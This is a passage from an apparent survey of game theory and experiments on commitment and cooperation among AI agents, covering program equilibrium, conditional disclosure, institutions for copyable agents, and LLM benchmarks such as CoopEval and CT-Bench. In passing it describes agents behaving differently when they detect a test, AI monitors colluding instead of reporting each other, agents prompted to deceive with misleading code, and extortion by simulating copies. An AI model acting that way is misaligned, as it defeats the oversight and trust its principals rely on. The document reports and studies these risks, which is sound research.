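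Among people, the difficulty of getting extra identities limits this trick, since someone who wants a hundred votes needs accomplices or forged papers. A firm can start a hundred copies of an agent, pay only for the computing time, and delete them after the vote. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on feedback from user accounts, since one party's agents could open thousands of accounts and use them all to rate answers.

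A marketplace can give one vote to each verified principal, however many agents it runs. Someone must then check identities, and a large company may still register its subsidiaries separately. A fee for each identity deters duplicate identities only if it exceeds what an extra vote is worth, and it may keep out small traders. The marketplace could also weight votes by deposit, so that splitting a deposit among ten agents brings no advantage, but this gives wealthier participants more votes. Firms may accept that for a rule about payment times, much as shareholders do, but it would be hard to defend for deciding how a chatbot should advise students who need a grant.

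## Theory for agents whose code can be read, simulated or copied

A firm can distort a vote by starting a hundred copies of its agent, but other properties of software may help agents cooperate. A firm can publish the program that makes its decisions, and another firm can run that program to see what it would do, then write its own program to respond to the result. In Filan (2026), *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld compares source code to a country's constitution, or to a policy of never negotiating with terrorists. Outsiders can learn something from either about how a government will choose, but nobody can read a person's decision procedure line by line or run it in advance.

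These abilities are directly relevant to the commitment problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A can secure cooperation if it is able to commit to cooperating if and only if B does. But if B makes the same promise, each promise refers only to the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fulfil the two promises.

A program game makes such promises precise. Each principal submits a program without knowing what the other has submitted. Each program then reads the other's code and chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each principal, in which no principal would gain by changing only its own program.

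### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both principals submit this program, each gets 2 with the standard payoffs. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so neither principal gains by changing its program. No court has to enforce the deal, but the computer must run the programs as written, and neither principal may replace its program once the other principal's program has read it.

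Tennenholtz extends the idea to games with any number of players. A player's threat point is the highest payoff it can secure when all the others try to keep that payoff low. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1. If the players can reach a combination of payoffs by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one, and nobody gets less than their threat point, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. In that equilibrium, each player submits a program that lists the agreed strategies and punishes any player whose program differs.

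This approach is fragile because the texts must match exactly. Oesterheld points out in the interview that an extra space would prevent cooperation. So would writing the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two firms could agree on a text before a single transaction, but firms that write their agents separately, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to produce the same one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that earlier work discussed only informally whether an agent should cooperate with anything other than an exact copy. Tolerating small differences in the text would be unsafe, because changing one word can turn a program that cooperates into one that defects. A more robust program has to respond to what the other program does.

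### Simulating the other program

A program can choose its action by simulating the other program and copying what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that has a small probability *e* of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

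Suppose both principals submit this program with *e* = 0.1. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating outright, so a chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average. The last run cooperates and each run above it copies that action, so both programs cooperate.

To see whether A could do better, suppose B submits Oesterheld's program and A submits one that cooperates with it with probability *q*. B's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. With the standard payoffs, A gets 1, plus 2 if B cooperates, minus 1 if A cooperates. A's expected payoff is therefore

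1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*.

If *e* is below 1/2, A's expected payoff rises with *q*, so A does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. A program that always defects gets 1 + 2*e*, or 1.2 when *e* is 0.1. If *e* is above 1/2, A does best by always defecting. This limit on *e* depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 each and a lone defector gets 4, where the limit is 2/3.

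When the standard game is repeated, grim trigger sustains cooperation if the probability of another round is at least 1/2. The same threshold applies here to 1 − *e*, the probability of going one simulation deeper. Oesterheld likens his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Each simulation takes the place of a round. Simulation could help even where real repetition fails, as with the two gunslingers, because it reveals a betrayal before anyone has fired. But A's program must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in reality and get a payoff of 3.

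With three players, the simulations can multiply without limit. A program that simulates each of the other two with probability 0.9 starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.8 more on average. A program could instead pick one player at random to simulate, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this can leave it unable to determine which player to punish. If A simulates B and B defects, B may only have been punishing C. Reputation systems have the same problem when they record what a trader did but not who the other party was.

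Cooper and colleagues give every program the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Each program can then simulate everyone and have access to the whole simulated history. These programs can support any combination of payoffs that gives every player more than its threat point. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

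Shared random numbers also let agents divide gains more evenly. In the earlier example of two self-driving cars, a shared coin toss gives the passengers 4 each, while programs that randomise separately can give them at most 3.2 each if both are to do equally well.

### Looking for a proof

A program can also search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If its logic is sound, a defector can never exploit it. The outcome is less clear when two copies of the program meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other's cooperation depends on the same condition.

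Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that the two copies cooperate. Under this theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If S had a proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, making S true. The system can prove this from the copies' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. The argument still works if the programs only check proofs up to some sufficiently large length, so a real computer could in principle run them.

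The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect end up defecting, even though this rule looks more trusting, because the same argument now applies to defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its logical system, this program also cooperates with the more cautious program, which defects against it.

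Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that his simulating program and several proof-based ones all cooperate with one another, but not with the copy-checker. Two firms can therefore cooperate using different methods, as long as each chooses a program that responds to the other program's behaviour rather than requiring identical text.

### Revealing information on conditions

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues (2010) put the idea more abstractly in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*. Each player may choose a commitment device, which selects an action based on the device the other player chose. The paper proves that in any two-player game, such devices can support every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least its threat point. The devices avoid circular promises by responding to the other device's identity instead of its decision, so they are as fragile as the copy-checker.

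These results assume that everyone knows the payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends them to private information. Each party's device determines the party's action and whether its private information is revealed, and both can depend on the other parties' devices.

The earlier dispute, in which B is equally likely to be tough or weak, shows why this helps. A's best offer is 0.1, which leaves A with 0.65 on average. A weak B accepts and gets 0.1, while a tough B fights and gets 0.4. A tough B gains nothing by simply proving its type.

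Now suppose B's program shows the proof only if A's program commits A to giving a tough B 0.45 and a weak B 0.15. A's program makes those offers if it receives the proof, and offers 0.1 if it doesn't. Nobody fights, A expects 0.70, and both types of B get 0.05 more than before. If A submits a program without this commitment, A receives no proof and can expect at most 0.65. No mechanism that relied on B's unverified claims could offer these terms, because a weak B would claim to be tough and collect 0.45.

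Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. The devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each party, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the others minimized its payoff without revealing their own information. The payoffs need not be incentive compatible because nobody can lie, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which depends on incentive compatibility, no longer applies. Conditional disclosure also helps when information has a second use. In their example, inspectors measuring a country's military strength would also discover its weak point. The country turns them away and a war may follow, although it might have admitted them if it could have made the visit conditional on a guarantee against attack.

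The result depends on strong assumptions. Each party must be able to prove exactly what it knows, using proofs that nobody can forge. A's program must also control everything A does with the information. If A's employees could read B's proof in the agent's logs and act on it themselves, the program's guarantee would not protect B. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe their model as an ideal and say current systems lack these abilities.

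An agent marketplace could come closest to meeting these assumptions for facts such as test results or production costs. The theorem would cover a firm's reservation price only if that price came from an auditable calculation that nobody at the firm could override.

### Too many equilibria, and races to commit

Folk theorems show that many lopsided outcomes are possible, as well as good ones. Oesterheld gives an example in which one player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates 60% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first player gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. The first accepts this because the second's program would defect against any other program, leaving the first with 1. If each principal submits a program that defects unless it gets the favoured role, both programs defect, so the principals still have to bargain over which programs to submit. Mutual defection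 also remains an equilibrium, as it does with mediators and contracts.

Duclaux and colleagues found that when successful programs spread through a simulated population, more transparency led to more cooperation. This kind of selection may help agents that trade in large numbers, but it offers little to two firms negotiating a single large contract.

A principal that commits first can pick the equilibrium it likes best. Clifton warns that this can lead to commitment races, in which AI agents or their overseers hurry to bind themselves to demands or threats before others do. Both sides may then commit at once, like two drivers in Chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. Haste also leaves an agent less time to find out what the other side wants, or whether the other side has already committed. Clifton thinks transparency could either reduce or increase the danger. A country that watches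 a rival closely may detect a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but transparency also gives agents more reason to commit, because a commitment is more useful when others can see it.

Simulation can also cause problems by exposing what an agent would prefer to hide. Suppose a buyer's agent will pay up to 0.6 for an object that is worth nothing to its seller, and preparing for the talks costs the buyer 0.05. A seller that can run a copy of the agent can try higher and higher prices until the copy refuses, and then demand 0.6. The buyer expects to lose the 0.05 it would spend preparing, so it stays away and both miss a worthwhile trade. An extortionist could also test threats on a copy and make only those that work. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. They found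 that simulation benefits both players when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, but leaves both worse off in some other games.

A target can protect itself with a program that visibly refuses every threat. This deters an extortionist that simulates the target before deciding what to do, but not one that has already committed to carrying out its threats, so both sides again have a reason to commit early.

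### Making failed bargains less costly

Principals who cannot agree on an equilibrium may still be able to reduce the damage when their agents clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

Suppose two agents bargain over a contract, and each either insists on the larger share or gives way. If both give way, each gets 1. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both insist, they end up in a lawsuit that costs each principal 3. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each insists a quarter of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.75.

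The principals could agree to replace the lawsuit with arbitration, which costs each of them only 1. But if the agents take this into account, they insist half the time, and the milder conflict then occurs so much more often that each principal's expected payoff falls to 0.5.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this. Both principals instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if a clash would lead to a lawsuit, but to go to arbitration instead if they do clash.

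| Result of a clash | How agents bargain | Chance each insists | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Expecting a lawsuit | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Arbitration | Expecting arbitration | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Arbitration | As if a lawsuit would follow | 1/4 | 0.875 |

The change is safe in that nobody has to predict how the agents will bargain. As long as the agents behave as they would have anyway, neither principal can end up worse off, and both gain whenever there is a clash. Clifton mentions a related proposal, surrogate goals, for deflecting threats. An agent comes to care about something harmless that its principal does not value, in the hope that extortionists will threaten that instead.

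This only partly solves the problem of many equilibria, because it does not settle who gets the larger share. It also creates a new temptation, because A expects 1.25 instead of 0.875 if A's agent secretly insists every time while B's agent bargains as instructed. Each principal must therefore be able to check the other's instructions and confirm that the other's agent follows them.

### When the code does not reveal the behaviour

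All of these schemes need some way to connect the program a firm publishes with what its agent will do, which is difficult when the agent is built on a language model. The published program may be twenty readable lines that pass every decision to a neural network with billions of numerical weights. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call such networks opaque to other agents, which can learn little from the weights. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code for language models to interpret. This makes the strategies readable, but the language models interpret them only approximately.

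Proofs about large networks may be impossible to find. Oesterheld himself asks which real programs anyone can prove things about, and Filan reads the proof-based results as a model of agents with accurate beliefs about one another. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation is more practical, because a program can run a network without analyzing it. But the other firm must then hand over its weights, which may be trade secrets, and accept the kind of probing described above. Cooper and colleagues also suggest treating the prompts people write as the programs and having a language model interpret them. Firms could share prompts more easily than weights, but both firms would have to trust whoever runs the model.

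Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about one another. Suppose each principal can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. Then, if nobody randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Information about the other program therefore helps only if it concerns how that program will act.

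A firm might test a supplier's agent on a thousand sample deals. The agent could behave well in all of them and still cheat in the real one if it can tell that deal from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is testing them. Tests can deter cheating only if the real deal looks to the agent like another test, just as Oesterheld's program works only against opponents that cannot recognise a simulation.

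Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with preventing cooperation between agents, which is sometimes unwelcome. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another's work. Each system might do better by reporting the other's misconduct, but both might prefer that neither reports. Cooperation would then be collusion, so designers may want to limit how much the systems can learn about each other.

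### Would very capable agents solve the problem themselves?

Sufficiently capable agents might overcome commitment problems without help, by rewriting their own code so that they could not break a promise or by jointly building a new agent to carry out an agreement. Clifton expects AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves and model one another. If agents can solve commitment problems this way, private information would be the only one of Fearon's two main obstacles to remain.

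That could still be enough to cause a fight, because an agent that expects conflict has reason to exaggerate its strength. The optimist can reply that capable agents would first bind themselves to exchange information and then bargain. Di Giovanni and Clifton's theorem partly supports this reply, but only for information that the agents can prove. Whether an agent can prove its resolve depends largely on whether it acts for itself or for a principal. An agent with its own goals could in principle reveal its resolve by opening its code to inspection. If an agent acts for a firm, the relevant limit is how much loss the firm's owners will accept, which the agent's code cannot prove.

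The claim about commitment is also doubtful. A binding promise helps only if the other side can verify it. A more capable agent may be harder for others to understand, and if it can rewrite its code once, others need a reason to believe it won't do so again. Its principal may also be able to switch it off or replace it. Two equally capable agents might be able to verify each other's promises, but a large firm's agent might be unable to convince a small customer. Even if agents could commit perfectly, they would still have many possible agreements to choose from, and each would have a reason to commit first.

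### Copies, resets and shared models

Many human institutions assume that the party that made a promise will still be there when it falls due. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that this assumption fails for agents, which makes obligations harder to enforce. A firm can replace or rename an agent. It can also restore the agent to an earlier state, so an agent that cheated someone yesterday may have no record of it today.

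Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, using records of what each agent did and which model it used. The theory of repeated games supports holding operators accountable, because a firm has a future to protect and an agent it deletes after one job does not.

Törnberg applies this approach to scientific publishing. Agents can produce manuscripts much faster than anyone can check them, and they have no professional duty to review one another's work. He proposes that operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. He concedes that this system may reward superficial reviews and collusion, so someone would have to check the reviews.

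The effects of copying also depend on what a marketplace's rules treat as a copy. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated a market in which 16 providers and 16 exact copies of their planning skills served eight customers. They ran the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules.

| Status of the copy | Who owns the copied skill | Who must do the task | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
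| New supplier | The copy | The supplier that takes the task | That supplier |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | A temporary worker with no account | The original provider |
| Successor in a lineage | The copy | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the task |

The three runs used identical computations and differed only in the rights and duties. Gurney and Morstatter say the simulation shows nothing about incentives or efficiency. Every task succeeded, so nobody was held responsible for a failure.

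The choice would matter if a provider tried to escape its debts or promises. If each copy counts as a new supplier, a provider can move its skills into a new copy and abandon the original along with its obligations. Under the lineage rule, the copy inherits the original's standing commitments, which partly prevents this. But the marketplace must be able to recognise the copy, and a provider could disguise it by retraining it slightly. Gurney and Morstatter leave open how institutions should treat modified descendants and agents restored to an earlier state.

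Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence when they share a model. Suppose each of five agents judges correctly 80% of the time whether a supplier broke its contract. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they all run on the same model and make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more such agents doesn't help. Törnberg therefore recommends using reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their judgements before they see one another's. Copies of one model can more easily predict each other, which could help them cooperate but could equally help them collude against their principals.

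Törnberg agrees with Gurney and Morstatter that designers cannot assume human institutions will work for agents. Gurney and Morstatter point out that every theory of economic organisation rests on a single case, human beings, though they allow that the best institutions for agents may be familiar ones. Theorems about incentives carry over more readily than institutions do, because they concern payoffs and information, and the principals still have both. Rules most need to change where they rely on a fact about people that isn't true of software agents, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once or start again with no past.

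## Experiments on commitment among AI agents

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each make cooperation an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but theory doesn't show whether real agents will reach that equilibrium. Researchers have begun to test this with agents built on large language models (LLM agents). Experiments on people provide a baseline.

### People under shifting power

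Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, are hard to test separately using historical cases because governments often face both at once. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to separate them. The commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference. Private information may still matter in other situations, because people who already have a strong reason to attack may do so whatever they know about the other side. The subjects risked only money, but Quek reached similar conclusions from a case study of Japan's decisions before the Pacific War.

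Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied preventive wars, in which a declining side attacks before its rival grows stronger. High fighting costs almost eliminated these wars, but only when the rising side's first offer was large enough.

The two-period example from the theory of commitment shows why both conditions matter. A's chance of winning rises from 0.2 in the first period to 0.8 in the second, and B attacks at once if war costs each side 0.1. If war costs each side 0.25 instead, attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.25 = 1.35 to B. In the second period A can get 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 by fighting, so peace leaves B with at most 0.45. B therefore attacks unless A offers it at least 0.9 of the first period's prize.

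### Early experiments with language models

The first experiments on LLM agents mostly tested whether they would cooperate without special measures to help them. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of agents managed shared resources. Fontana and colleagues found that the models of that period were more forgiving and slower to retaliate than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

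Two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, cooperated less than other models and were more inclined to free-ride. This suggested that more advanced models might not be as cooperative as earlier ones. Developers can train or prompt a model to be more generous, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that this approach depends on every user and provider choosing to do so. A firm whose agent negotiates against others has a reason not to make it more generous.

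### CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues tested remedies meant to work among selfish agents. Their benchmark, CoopEval, uses four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all would do better if everyone cooperated.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are the standard ones used above.
- In the public goods game, three players each hold 1 and can pay it into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. Each gets 1.5 if all pay and 1 if nobody does, but a player who pays in 1 gets back only 0.5 of it.
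- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting pays until both charge 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business owner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the investor cooperates, the investor gets nothing and the owner gets 20.

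The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues told each of the six to maximise its own points. They hid the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels to make the models less likely to repeat memorised answers. Under most remedies, every combination of models played every game three times. Each model made 8,586 decisions, for a total of over 50,000.

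Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. In the simpler version, a player saw its partner's recent games, and in the fuller version it also saw the games of the partner's past partners. For mediators and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, the players voted, and the proposal with the most approvals won. Players could still decline to delegate to the winning mediator or to accept the winning contract.

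The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The scores for individual games come from applying the same scale to the reported payoffs.

| Remedy | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
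| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no remedy, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The newer models that did not reason before answering also defected, so reasoning cannot fully explain the decline in cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models. The result is weak evidence about the models' goodwill, because defecting is the right choice for a player told to maximise its own points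 in a single game.

### Selection among models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored best. All six models began with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew or shrank according to how it scored against the current mix, while the models themselves stayed the same throughout. If there were only two models and one consistently scored 1 point more than the other, its share would grow from 50% to about 73% in ten steps.

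Without a remedy, selection removed what little cooperation there was, because GPT-4o kept losing to partners that exploited it. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead brought the average close to 1, because models that defected or ignored a good mediator scored worse than models that cooperated with each other.

In the public goods game with contracts, average scores from the starting mix of models can mislead. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation, while Claude averaged only 0.85. A contract moves points between players, so one player can end up with more than its share of the gains. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that usually faded as GPT-4o and Qwen became rarer. In one simulation, Qwen fell from second place to second from last. Claude's average was very uncertain,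 with a standard error of 0.62.

The simulation selected among six existing models, so the scores near 1 don't show that cooperation would survive if an agent built to exploit the others arrived. Real users also choose models for their price and for many tasks besides bargaining. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

### Why the remedies differed

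Tewolde and colleagues' theorem applies to repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediators and contracts, yet average scores under these four remedies ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all of them, but the remedies differ in how much an agent has to guess about the other agents before it can safely cooperate.

In a repeated game, the first player to cooperate risks that the other will not. When agents rely on reputation, they take that risk with a new partner every round and must also interpret the partner's record. An agent that accepts a well-written contract or delegates to a suitable mediator does not have to guess whether the other player will cooperate.

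The scores for individual games fit this explanation. Repetition did nearly as well as contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and better than contracts in the trust game. Repetition's lower average comes entirely from the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. A partner that copies the other player's moves will then defect too.

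Another reason reputation failed is that models did not reward a good record. They defected in 80% to 100% of rounds against partners who had defected in the previous round, which is the punishment the theory requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so a selfish agent had little reason to build a good record.

Other results also suggest that the models were not following the reasoning in the proofs. They did worse with the fuller record, although the theorem depends on it. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when later rounds were less likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. They also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models wrote before choosing. Under reputation, 58%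 of these texts mentioned uncertainty about the other players, and none gave reciprocity as a reason. These written reasons agree with the models' behaviour, though they may not reveal what determined the choices.

Contracts did better than mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". The difference disappeared once selection had eliminated these models.

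The vote on proposals also helped, because a group needs only one good contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others did. The trust game was harder, and most models achieved this in only 50% to 67% of their proposals. A marketplace could get the same benefit by offering tested standard contracts, so that weak agents would not have to write their own.

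Reputation can work better than contracts. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players only have to settle on it. Models averaged 3.67 out of 5 with no remedy, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen still had trouble under contracts. When agents only need some assurance about what the others will do, a record of past behaviour may be enough, and a contract gives weaker models more to get wrong.

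### Contracts in code and in words

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements that players carry out over many turns, whereas CoopEval's contracts cover a single choice. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares. To enter a square, a player must give up one chip of its colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each also has two green chips, for the goal and any other green square. Players score only if they reach the goal, which earns them 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over.

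In the main version, players cannot swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, and either can refuse when the time comes. This creates the hold-up problem, since one player may help early and get nothing back. Each of six models from 2025 played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. With no contract, the players broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

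Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In a coded trading contract, the players agreed who would supply chips for which squares, and the game transferred them automatically. In a natural-language contract, the negotiation served as the agreement, and another language model checked whether it covered each move. A points contract committed a player to hand over up to 20 points if it reached the goal.

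On the 20 boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded trading contracts and 46% with natural-language contracts.

Players used the contract for about 2.6 squares per game under both types, so the natural-language contracts were not noticeably less generous. Each player needed two chips from the other, so even a good contract usually left one or two squares to arrange later. Players with coded contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game, while those with natural-language contracts proposed 1.4. Players who declined to trade cited the existing contract as the reason in 74% of cases with coded contracts and 94% with natural-language ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the natural-language contracts made the models too confident that they had already arranged enough.

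This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code. Players with a coded contract saw a short summary of its terms and had to confirm it, whereas players with a natural-language contract had only the conversation. A plain-English document that listed each square might have worked as well as code. The judge was probably not the main problem, since Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved, though this check would not reveal moves it wrongly refused.

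Another version of the game tested whether commitment was the obstacle by letting players swap chips on the spot, so nobody had to trust a promise. On the boards where each side needed the other, players without a contract earned 93% of the highest possible joint score. The best type of contract raised this only to 95%, a much smaller gain than when players had to rely on promises.

When promises are not binding, a model that keeps them can score far below one that breaks them. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on the same boards. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 promises and broke 96, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 and broke 9. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. A coded trading contract raised Qwen's average to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5, so both models gained, but the one that had kept most of its promises gained more.

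CT-Bench also contains a situation that resembles shifting power. On some boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour. One player must then rely on its partner near the end, when the partner may no longer need anything in return. Partners in this position broke 30% of their promises on those squares. With a points contract, which could give them a share of the other player's winnings, the rate fell to 21%. The drop is modest but in the direction theory predicts when a contract gives the stronger side a reason to keep helping.

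### Who gains when one side needs the other more

On 40 of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. Coded trading contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, while the stronger player's score did not change significantly. A firm with a strong bargaining position might therefore see little reason to let its agent sign such a contract.

Both players could have gained from a trade. If the weaker player needs one chip from the stronger, the stronger player loses 5 points by giving it up, and the weaker player goes from 0 to about 75. Both are better off if the weaker player gives between 5 and about 75 points in return. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the weaker player agreed to give 18 points, which on these figures would leave the stronger player with 83 and the weaker with 57.

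The models seldom found such deals. Without a contract, no pair on these boards reached an outcome that beat what each player could get alone. With points contracts, 10% of pairs did, and with coded trading contracts, 6% did. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a trading contract is hard to exploit because the stronger player has to plan a new route and negotiate the terms for it at the same time. In 49% of the coded trading contracts on these boards, the players agreed to cover the same number of squares each, which looks fair but offers little to a player who could have finished anyway.

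### Agents that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium offers agents another way to commit, since a program can make its action depend on the code of the program it meets. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether language models can understand a strategy from its code. The researchers asked models to predict whether each of 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code, so it did not depend on recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on programs that randomise.

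Committing through code requires more than this test measures. The 239 programs respond to an opponent's moves, not its code, and the question concerned only one very simple opponent. An error rate of 12% to 16% would also be too high for an agent that reads another agent's program once and then stakes a large sum on the result.

In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's code as input. The agents then saw the results, read each other's latest program and wrote new ones, for ten exchanges in all. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes one of that colour.

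Some agents were told to deceive when it would help, for instance by writing misleading code. They tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, and only they used feints. Agents told to avoid deception relied mostly on countermeasures, and also copied their opponents' moves. The agents told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents in either game, which is some evidence that readable code limits what a deceiver can gain. But the same model wrote the programs on both sides, and a stronger model might write code that a weaker one misreads.

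Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast their work with an earlier study in which transparent reinforcement-learning agents did not settle on cooperation. Lin and colleagues independently had a language model repeatedly improve one program against another whose code was fixed, using the payoffs and software tests as feedback. Their method succeeded in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Such tasks mainly require agents to act together, so these results don't show that readable code would stop an agent from defecting when defecting would bring a higher payoff.

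### Free enforcement and known payoffs

In CoopEval, mediators always followed their published plans, and contracts took effect without a fee. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 1.84 points with contracts and 1.77 with repetition, which needs no enforcer, so a fee of more than about 0.07 points per player per game would make repetition the better choice. In the public goods game, contracts would keep their lead up to a fee of about 0.27. CT-Bench's coded contracts were equally easy to enforce, because the game moved the chips itself and gave a score of 0 to any player who could not supply a promised chip. A marketplace, however, would have to collect from a firm that might dispute the terms or have deleted its agent.

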